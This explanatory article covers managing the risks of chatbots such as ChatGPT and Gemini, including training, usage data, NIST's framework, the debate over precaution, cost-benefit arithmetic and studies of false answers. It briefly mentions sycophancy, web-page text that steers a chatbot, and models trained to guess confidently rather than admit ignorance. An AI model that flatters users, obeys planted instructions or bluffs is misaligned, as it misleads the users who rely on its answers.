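# Managing the risks of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard

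## What ChatGPT and Bard are, and what it means to manage their risks

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard, renamed Gemini in 2024, are chatbots. They answer users in conversation using a language model, a program trained to generate text. People use them to draft emails, look up facts, plan meals, ask about symptoms and talk over their troubles. Some of the answers are wrong, and a few of the wrong ones hurt people. Managing the risks of a chatbot means working out which harms it could cause, how likely and how severe they are, and which changes would reduce them enough to justify the drawbacks. The possible harms range from a ruined meal to human extinction, which some AI researchers and executives warned of in 2023.

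The developer and the deployer share responsibility for managing a chatbot's risks. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI and Google do both for their own chatbots, but they also sell access to their models to other companies, which use them to build their own products.

### How developers build and serve a chatbot

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and two universities, describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Strictly, it works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the function again on the longer string until the answer is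 complete. Billions of numbers called weights determine what the function computes, and training is the process of setting them.

Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is only a predictor. It has absorbed a great deal of information about the world because that information helps with prediction, but the training objective rewards likely text, which includes common misconceptions.

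Post-training turns the predictor into a model that answers questions. Chatterji and colleagues list the usual methods: training on example questions paired with ideal responses, reinforcement learning against a second model that grades each response, and, for mathematics and code, reinforcement learning against a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The grading model usually learns from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers also write rules for the model's behaviour and train it to follow them. Most refusals come from this stage, and so do some faults. A grader trained on human preferences can score pleasing answers above correct ones, which is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

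Users reach this model only through a product that the deployer builds around it. The product starts with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions sent to the model with every query. Filters, usually smaller models, screen what the user types and what the chatbot is about to display. A memory feature stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model. Web search and other tools fetch documents or carry out tasks. The model receives instructions, memories and search results as one long string of text, so a sentence planted on a web page can sometimes steer a chatbot that reads it.

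Anyone fixing a fault has to choose which layer to change. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude and differ between companies.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer | Months; in practice, with the next model |
| Post-training | The developer; sometimes a deployer, through paid fine-tuning | Days to weeks, plus fresh testing |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the product | Minutes to hours |
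| Filters | The developer, the deployer or both | Hours to move a threshold, weeks to train a new filter |
| Memory, search and tools | Whoever runs the product; often the user, in the settings | At once to switch off, months to build |

The layers that are quickest to change tend to have the weakest effect. The rest of the model's input can outweigh a line in the system prompt, and the model may not follow that line in a long conversation. Retraining has a stronger effect, but it changes the model for every user at once and can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. In practice, companies work on several layers together. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes parental controls that the company added in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and continuing changes to how it trains its models to respond to distress.

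When different companies develop and deploy a chatbot, each controls different ways of managing its risks. The Brookings commentary *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT* points out that the developer cannot see everything a customer does with the model, the customer took no part in building it, and neither has a full view of the finished system. These problems remain, although the commentary's examples of what ChatGPT could not do, such as counting to four, are outdated.

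### From answering to acting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a timeline in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024, after the models it then ran on.

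Early versions of ChatGPT could only reply with text, and they had no information more recent than their training data. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that people first used ChatGPT for help with writing and code. He said they have since moved on to subjects that need current information, including health and finance, for which ChatGPT now searches the web.

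The larger change is the agent, a language model with tools that let it act over many steps. OpenAI introduced a line of personal agents called dots in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that dots run all the time and act without a prompt. They monitor a user's email and calendar, browse the web on a remote computer, sign in to websites with the user's permission and make purchases, though the user must confirm every payment. They are on by default for companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan.

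The confirmation step matters to a risk manager because it lets a person check an agent's action before it happens. When a chatbot only answers questions, a person may catch a mistake before it has consequences. An agent acts without that check unless the product adds one, as a confirmation screen does for payments. Users may not read the screen, however.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion in late September. In December the company still gave it as more than 1.2 billion and disclosed over 100 million paying customers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October that the Gemini app had reached one billion monthly users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet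 stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026), up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). These are the companies' own counts, and they understate ChatGPT's lead because someone who opens an app once a month is included in a monthly count but usually not in a weekly one.

Most of what is known about how people use chatbots comes from OpenAI's studies of its own logs. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards, took one message from each, and had language models sort the messages into categories so that no human read them. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 29% of messages, while information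 seeking and writing made up 24% each. Programming made up only 4.2%.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues call this fairly small and contrast it with an earlier estimate, based on online posts, that ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses. The share is small, but ChatGPT was receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

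The sample also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users had deleted, banned accounts, people who were not logged in, and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. These exclusions are reasonable on privacy grounds, but they remove several of the groups a risk manager would most want to know about.

Studies from outside OpenAI report more varied results. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and found that most were work-related and asked the chatbot to produce something. WildChat's contributors got free access in return for sharing their transcripts, so they may not resemble ordinary users. A different paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal use made up more than half of use in four large countries,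 with shares of 63.7% in Brazil, 61.5% in India, and about 55% in both Pakistan and Nigeria. It counted coursework separately, so its shares are not exactly comparable with OpenAI's split between work and everything else.

The newest figures suggest that people are delegating tasks to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. Images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. These data cover only individual plans, and OpenAI concedes in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent, probably understates business and technical use.

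### The vocabulary of risk

Take an ordinary question. A parent with a feverish toddler asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give.

The *hazard*, or source of possible harm, is a wrong dose in the answer. *Exposure* is how many people or conversations are in a situation where the harm could occur, here the number of parents who ask. *Likelihood* is the chance that one such conversation ends in harm. For that to happen, the answer must be wrong, the parent must act on it without checking the bottle, and the dose must be far enough off to injure the child. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, which for paracetamol ranges from a fever that lasts longer than necessary to liver failure. Risk combines likelihood with severity.

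Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit. Suppose a million parents ask each week, one answer in 1,000 is wrong, one parent in ten acts on a wrong answer unchecked, and one wrong dose in 50 causes an injury. Then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 2 injuries a week.

The likelihood per conversation is one in 500,000, which sounds negligible until one multiplies it by the exposure.

But parents gave wrong doses before chatbots existed. *Marginal risk* is the risk a chatbot adds to what people could do or suffer without it. If the same million parents would have caused 1.5 injuries a week using package leaflets and web forums instead, the chatbot's marginal risk is half an injury a week.

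The developer then adds a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. It trains the model to ask for the child's weight and the strength of the medicine before naming a dose, and wrong answers fall by four-fifths. The *residual risk*, which is the risk left after safeguards, is then 0.4 injuries a week. That is lower than the 1.5 without any chatbot, so the marginal risk is now negative and the product prevents injuries on balance. A company that looks only at harms involving its product would prefer that the chatbot refuse to discuss doses at all, because that would reduce those harms to zero, even though total injuries would return to 1.5 a week.

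Some factors in the calculation are much harder to know than others. The developer can estimate exposure by classifying its logs and can measure the error rate by testing. But it can't directly observe whether the parent acted on the answer or what happened to the child. It also can't observe the baseline for marginal risk, which is often the least certain number and the one the conclusion depends on.

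### Four functions, and why chatbots strain them

The best-known American scheme for managing AI risks is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House directed the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Misinformation is a fairly central concern with chatbots because they can write fluent falsehoods.

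The online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* summarizes each of the framework's four functions in one line. The example of the feverish toddler makes them easier to understand.

- *Govern* means setting up accountability, culture and processes for AI risk. Somebody at the company is responsible for medical answers and has the authority to hold up a release over them.
- *Map* means identifying and categorising risks in context. The company notices that parents ask about doses, often at night and in a hurry.
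- *Measure* means analysing and assessing the risks so identified. Testers run a few thousand dosing questions and pharmacists mark the answers.
- *Manage* means ranking the risks and responding to them. The company picks a safeguard, decides whether it can accept what remains, and keeps watching.

This works well for a program with one job. The maker of software that reads chest scans knows who will use it and on what, so it can draw the map before the product ships. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't do that. Ma and colleagues contrast older chatbots, built for customer service or another set domain, with general-purpose systems, which are so open-ended that a list of application areas written in advance won't capture how people use them. Their Australian users asked about housing, immigration and healthcare in the same text box that others used for fiction.

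Individual users also broaden their use over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried. This count is cumulative and can only rise, so the doubling is a little less impressive than it sounds. But a survey of what people do in their first month would still miss half the kinds of task they try by month six. The count also uses 53 categories chosen by OpenAI, so it misses new uses within a category the person has already tried.

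If the map leaves out a use, the other functions miss it too, because nobody tests for it or assigns a safeguard to it. The split between developer and deployer makes this problem worse, because a small firm with a tutoring app may know its users, while the company that can retrain the model has never heard of them.

Developers can partly get around this in two ways. They can map risks by starting from possible harms and asking how a conversation on any subject might lead to an injury, a fraud or a leaked secret, as NIST did in its July 2024 supplement on the risks of generative AI. They can also keep mapping after release by classifying live conversations and looking for unlisted uses. This second method finds a use only after people have taken it up. The company can respond the same day by rewriting the system prompt, adjusting a filter's threshold or switching off a tool, but retraining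 the model takes longer.

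## Acting before harm is proven without stopping development

A company that spots a new use of its chatbot in the logs rarely has proof that the use hurts anyone. It has some worrying conversations, a rough error rate and a guess at what users did next. It can wait for proof of harm before changing the feature, withdraw the feature until it is shown to be safe, or add safeguards now while people keep using it.

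Ivana Bartoletti, a specialist in privacy and AI governance, made an early case for adding safeguards while development continues. In May 2023, when about 100 million people were using ChatGPT and Bard, she accepted in the Irish Examiner's *Another warning about the AI apocalypse?* that the risks were sobering, but she expected huge advances and wanted countries to agree on some global rules. She thought visions of a *Terminator*-style apocalypse distracted people from the real risks. The following month, Bauman similarly argued in *Now we know the risks of AI* that governments should build risk mitigation into policy at once and combine several tools, because none is enough alone.

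Almost everybody would like the benefits of chatbots without the harms, but people disagree about what to do before harm is proven. Some think governments should wait for much stronger evidence before they intervene, and others think developers should hold back until they have much stronger evidence of safety. Both groups have good arguments.

### The case for waiting

Thierer (2016) defends waiting at length in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer's default is "innovation allowed", which means that anyone may try a new technology or business model unless the government makes a compelling case beforehand that serious harm would follow. Society would deal with most problems after they appear, through social norms, education, self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law.

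His best argument, about how people learn, comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned against "trial without error". If people had to know how things would turn out before acting, they could never act, and the hazards that a new technology would have reduced would remain. For example, a rule that barred chatbots from discussing children's paracetamol doses until someone proved the chatbots safe would leave in place the injuries that parents already cause without them, and nobody would count those injuries against the rule.

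Defenders of this view also point to the internet. The essay *Permissionless Innovation* (2018), which shares the main title of Thierer's book, quotes Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, crediting the approach with extraordinary economic growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no one can know how much growth stricter rules in the 1990s would have allowed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from the same history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They note that early technical decisions persisted after their risks became apparent.

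Thierer does accept that precaution may be right where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he mentions government limits on uranium and bazookas. He also objects only to precautions that governments impose, not to those that businesses or families choose for themselves, so he could welcome OpenAI's parental controls and still oppose a law requiring them. He and Bartoletti may not be far apart on voluntary safeguards, but they differ over whether governments should make safeguards compulsory.

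Thierer's criteria fit chatbots badly, though. An overdose is tangible and can be irreversible, but it is improbable in any one conversation and isn't a catastrophe for society. He classes psychological harm as intangible, which counts against precaution, yet distress that builds over months of conversation can end in physical injury. A government that applied his table strictly would wait in nearly every case chatbot companies face.

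Waiting by default also provides no signal for when to stop waiting. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that it was "much too early to think about regulation", and the economist Andrew McAfee saying much the same about AI policy. That view was reasonable for a program that played Go, but neither quotation includes a test for when it is no longer too early.

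### The case for holding back

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who favours safeguards before harm is proven already accepts this form. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners drew up in 1998, is stronger and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

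Supporters of the precautionary principle need not ask innovators to prove that they will cause no harm of any kind, which is how Thierer describes the principle. Nobody could meet that standard. Medicines licensing is a fairer model. Before selling a drug, a manufacturer must show that its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use, but doesn't have to show that it is harmless.

The argument for making developers prove their models are safe rests on incentives. Developers know how they trained their models and what their internal tests found, and outsiders mostly don't. If the public has to prove harm, developers benefit from that ignorance, whereas having to prove safety gives them a reason to pay for the research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 in which calls for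 evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industries. Bommasani and colleagues also use these industries as warnings, but they don't assume that AI companies have the same motives.

Commercial pressure strengthens the case for acting before harm is proven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that many AI harms fall on people other than the company or its customers. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

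Holding back a technology also harms people. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that steps to avert a catastrophe make no sense if they create catastrophic risks themselves. The licensing model is also hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A drug company can run a trial for one condition in one group of patients, but a chatbot company would have to show safety across uses that, as the Australian conversation logs suggest, nobody can list in advance. A regulator that required proof for every use would in effect ban the product, while one that accepted good evidence about the most dangerous uses would be close to Bartoletti's position.

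### Why good evidence tends to come late

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised putting less faith in forecasts and keeping technologies easy to correct.

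The argument for acting early is strongest for decisions that later become hard to reverse. It is much weaker for the wording of a chatbot's system prompt, which a company can rewrite quickly however many people use the product. The company can't so quickly change the habits of a billion users, or the software that other firms have built on its model. Developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them at all, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

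Waiting for better information may also make intervention less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Regulators may have to step in before the losses fully materialise, because once losses spread through the market, even an intervention based on complete information may no longer work.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, said only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. It also warned that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities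 and their risks increased suddenly.

Harm takes time to prove partly because standard tests can miss it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on standard tests.

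But people cause much of the delay and can shorten it. Developers withhold information about training data and internal tests, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. Major laws take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Their approach is the most promising way to ease the dilemma, because a rule that makes companies disclose what they know is useful even if the feared harm turns out to be small. But someone still has to decide what to do about a chatbot while the evidence comes in.

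Modelling, adversarial testing and comparison with earlier technologies all count as evidence of risk, even before anyone has been injured, though they vary in strength. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. If pharmacists test a chatbot and find wrong doses in its answers, that is good evidence of a hazard even if no child has yet come to harm.

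### Two legal tests of proportion

Acting early raises the question of how much to do. Courts in the European Union, Canada and many other places use a proportionality test to answer a similar question when a government restricts people's rights or freedoms. The measure must be *suitable*, meaning it advances a legitimate aim; *necessary*, meaning no milder measure would achieve the aim as well; and *balanced*, meaning its burden doesn't outweigh its benefits.

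Suppose a government wants to forbid chatbots from discussing children's medicine doses. If the aim is to reduce injuries to children, the ban isn't even suitable, because on the previous section's invented figures injuries would rise from 0.4 to 1.5 a week. If the aim is to prevent all injuries caused by chatbots, the ban is both suitable and necessary, since a chatbot with safeguards still causes some. It could then fail only at the final balancing step. Because the outcome depends so much on how the government words its aim, a sensible reviewer looks at the wording first.

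The test limits what public authorities may do, whereas British health and safety law places duties on businesses. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and safety engineers usually speak of reducing risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The standard reading comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time and trouble. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice would be *grossly* disproportionate to the risk, and the employer must show this.

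The word "grossly" weights the comparison towards safety, so a precaution is still compulsory if it costs slightly more than the harm it averts. Parliament didn't write the rule with chatbots in mind, but a chatbot company can use it to judge whether it has done too little. The rule goes well with the proportionality test, which a government can use to judge whether it has done too much.

### A worked example

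These figures are invented for illustration. In one year, a chatbot feature produces 100 units of benefit and has a 10% chance of causing 300 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.10 × 300 = 30 units. A safeguard removes 70% of the harm, but the money spent on it and the usefulness lost total 5 units.

Without any action, the feature is worth 100 − 30 = 70. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.70 × 30 = 21 and costs 5, which raises the feature's value to 70 + 21 − 5 = 86. A ban prevents the full loss of 30 but also gives up the benefit of 100, so the resulting value is 0.

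These results depend on the 10%, so it helps to find the probabilities at which the answer changes. Call the chance of harm *p*. The safeguard pays for itself when the harm it removes is worth more than its cost:

0.70 × 300 × *p* > 5, so *p* > 5/210, or about 2.4%.

A ban beats doing nothing when the expected harm exceeds the benefit:

300 × *p* > 100, so *p* > 1/3, or about 33%.

| Chance of harm | Value with no action | Value with the safeguard | Value under a ban |
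|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 94.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 70 | 86 | 0 |
| 40% | −20 | 59 | 0 |

If the probability of harm is below 2.4%, Thierer's advice to leave the feature alone gives the best result. Above 33%, a ban is better than no action, but the safeguard is better than both. Even if the harm were certain, the safeguarded feature would be worth 100 − 5 − 90 = 5 units, slightly more than a ban. With these figures, a ban is never the best choice as long as the safeguard is available and works as described. People who debate only whether to ban a feature or leave it alone may therefore overlook a better option.

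The British rule makes the safeguard easier to justify. If a court treated a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeded three times the harm averted, the company would have to spend up to 63 units on this safeguard. Since the safeguard costs 5 units, the company would have to install it unless the chance of harm were below about 0.8%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The sum adds everyone's gains and losses together, but the people who gain are often not the people who lose. The 100 units might be minor conveniences for millions of users plus some revenue, while the 300 might fall on a few families. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, which cause victims psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't bear. If the company in the example bears only a tenth of any harm, the safeguard saves it 2.1 units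 but costs it 5, so it would decline on commercial grounds. The safeguard would be worthwhile for the company only if the chance of harm reached about 24%, ten times the level at which it is worthwhile for society. Even when the company does pay for the harm, a positive total doesn't settle whether it is fair to injure some people for the convenience of others.

The probability is also rarely known. Perhaps the team can say only that it lies between 1% and 20%. The safeguard produces a net loss of 2.9 units if the probability is 1% and a net gain of 37 if it is 20%. The safeguard might also work less well than its designers hope, but at a 10% chance of harm it is worth adding even if it removes only 17% of the harm. A low-burden safeguard can therefore make sense even when much is uncertain. The same reasoning doesn't support a ban, which is worse than doing nothing by 97 units at a probability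 of 1% and by 40 at 20%.

Irreversible harm changes the result more. The example counts only one year of harm, as though the damage could then be repaired. Suppose instead that the damage lasts ten years and amounts to 3,000 units. At the same 10% probability, doing nothing now has a value of −200, while the safeguard is worth 5 units, only slightly more than the 0 for a ban. Once the harm exceeds about 3,170 units, a ban is the best option. Advocates of strong precaution therefore have a point that was not apparent from the first set of figures. The most extreme cases are the unlikely catastrophes behind calls to pause the development of the most advanced models, where the answer depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured.

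Waiting to learn more can have value. If the 10% is the chance that the feature is the harmful kind, and three months of testing before release would settle the matter, a company that waits loses a quarter of the year's benefit but can cancel a harmful feature. It ends up with about 68 units in expectation, whether the harm would be 300 or 3,000. Releasing the safeguarded feature at once yields 86 units in expectation if the harm is 300, so the company shouldn't wait, but only 5 if the harm is 3,000, so it should. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that when an action can't be undone and more information is on its way, there is value in not acting yet.

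Real tests seldom give such clear results, and Wildavsky was right that people learn some things only from use. The company also has to consider whether the evidence will arrive in time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, rejects waiting to observe harm before mitigating it when the harm would be severe. But it defers work on some risks that depend on abilities AI systems don't yet have, because mitigations are much easier to design once developers know how an ability arises. The paper justifies this delay by claiming that AI progress doesn't usually come in large sudden jumps, provided that inputs such as computing power grow steadily. If that claim is wrong, the deferred risks could arrive before developers have mitigations ready.

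### Who chooses the numbers

Some critics object to the whole method. Any such calculation needs a figure for the harm, and choosing one, such as 300, is a value judgment, even if it looks technical in a spreadsheet. People disagree about how bad it is to mislead a lonely person or erode an employee's skills. *Risk Regulation of Generative AI* (Lamchek and Trieu, 2026) discusses at length the work of the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that regulating AI through risk already takes a moral stance, because it typically assumes that people will adopt the technology despite its harms. Regulators then try to fix the product and may never ask whether anyone should deploy it. They also tend to leave out harms that are hard to quantify.

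Lamchek and Trieu found signs of this in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Australian government agencies. The agencies relied mainly on staff to check the output, along with readiness tests and contractual assurances from vendors. They largely ignored the effects on teamwork and on people's abilities in the long run, which are hard to rate on a scale from very low to very high. In New South Wales, the official risk framework didn't apply to widely available commercial AI products that an agency used as intended and without customisation, so agencies didn't have to consider these effects in such cases.

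Kaminski partly answers her own criticism by pointing out that "not all risk regulation is the same", and Lamchek and Trieu adopt this point. A government that regulates by risk can still prohibit uses it finds unacceptable, as the European Union's AI Act does. It can also require a licence before release, or let injured people sue when safeguards fail. Her criticism applies mostly to what she calls light-touch regulation, in which companies and agencies assess themselves and regulators step in afterwards, if at all.

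This answers the charge that a risk-based regulator can never say no. It still involves value choices, but abandoning the arithmetic wouldn't remove them, because a regulator who bans a feature without calculating anything has also decided how much the users' convenience is worth, without writing the figure down. The better remedy is to publish the assumptions: which harms the company counted, how it weighed them, which ones it left out because it couldn't measure them, and whether refusing to deploy was ever an option. A parent who thinks 300 is too low for an injured child can then say so, and anyone can redo the calculation with a higher figure.

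## Listing the ways a chatbot can cause harm

A company needs a list of harms, which risk managers call a register, before it can publish which ones it counted. Each entry gives the cause of a harm, the people affected, how the chatbot's output leads to the injury, the evidence, and what remains uncertain.

The list can begin with chatbots giving voters the wrong deadline. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested eight of them on questions about the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. When the testers asked for the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). The real deadline was a week earlier, and the wrong date was apparently taken from election day itself. This error could harm Pennsylvanians who wait until late to request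 a postal ballot. They would lose their vote if they asked the chatbot, believed its answer, missed the deadline and then failed to vote in person. The evidence is a single wrong answer in a test, and nobody knows how many voters received the same answer or lost a vote because of it.

Writing out the path from a chatbot's wrong answer to a lost vote shows where a safeguard, such as a link to the state's election office, could prevent the harm. It also keeps a team from listing "hallucination" as a harm, when it is a cause that may harm many people or nobody. The team can also note how strong the evidence is for each step. In this example, a test showed that the chatbot gave a wrong answer, but the lost vote is conjecture. Very few entries are based on harm measured in real use.

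### NIST's twelve risks as a checklist

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the institute's supplement on generative AI, is a convenient place to start. Its twelve risks are:

| Risk | What it covers in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge about making weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident false answers |
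| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Encouragement of violence, self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it |
| Environmental impacts | The energy that training and running models consumes |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse answers for some groups, or too much sameness for everyone |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement or needless distrust |
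| Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation at scale |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the chatbot itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of real people without their consent, such as those users made with the chatbot Grok |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in data, models or software from suppliers |

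The categories overlap because some name an outcome and others name a source of harm. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong ballot deadline fits under confabulation, information integrity and human-AI configuration. A team should therefore use the list to identify harms, then count each one only once.

NIST also limited the list to risks that already had empirical evidence, deliberately leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems, such as an AI takeover. The list is more than two years old, and products have changed since then. An agent such as OpenAI's dots can misread a legitimate request and buy the wrong thing or delete the wrong file, and no entry clearly covers such mistakes. Sycophancy has no entry, and emotional dependence gets only a phrase. No entry deals with children or frail older people, for whom an ordinary answer may be dangerous.

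A company needs both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the review by Bengio and colleagues. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the questions about bias, privacy, copyright and the environment that the 2025 edition covered.

### False answers and over-reliance

Nearly every sentence in a model's training data follows the rules of grammar, so the model learns to write fluently. But many facts appear only a few times and follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out one state's postal voting deadline from the deadlines of the other 49. When the model lacks a fact like this, it still picks a likely next word, and so produces a plausible date in a confident sentence.

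Developers' tests can make this worse, as Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer cost three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right would be worth

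*p* − 3(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model trained on that scoring should say it doesn't know much more often.

Web search supplies missing facts, but the pages may be old or the model may combine reports from different dates. Search also seems to have made chatbots more likely to answer. The rating company NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later.

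The best-known measurement of false answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

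At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. The largest category was sourcing, at 31%, which includes missing links and links that don't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and the rate was between 18% and 22% for all four chatbots. The 45% figure is often repeated as though it were the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and without it the overall figure would be about 34%.

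Gemini's result may be partly due to how the broadcasters phrased their questions. Each question began by asking the chatbot to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users do, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. On the other hand, the broadcasters didn't try to trick the chatbots, and they had to choose the questions well in advance, which excluded some of the fast-moving stories that chatbots handle worst. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have an interest in the result, but their published examples are hard to dispute. In one, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

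The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two tests, the share of answers that the BBC itself rated as having significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. That is encouraging, but the samples were small (362 and 237 answers), the first test used several paid versions, and the second had fewer breaking stories.

The closest thing to a 2026 repeat of the EBU study is a replication by a Polish readership research body. Markowska reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) that the body presented similar results in January. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

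Tests of newer models give very different error rates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. In October, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. For questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude, made by Anthropic, gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the study bypassed the ordinary Claude product, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two ways of accessing Claude and found similar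 results.

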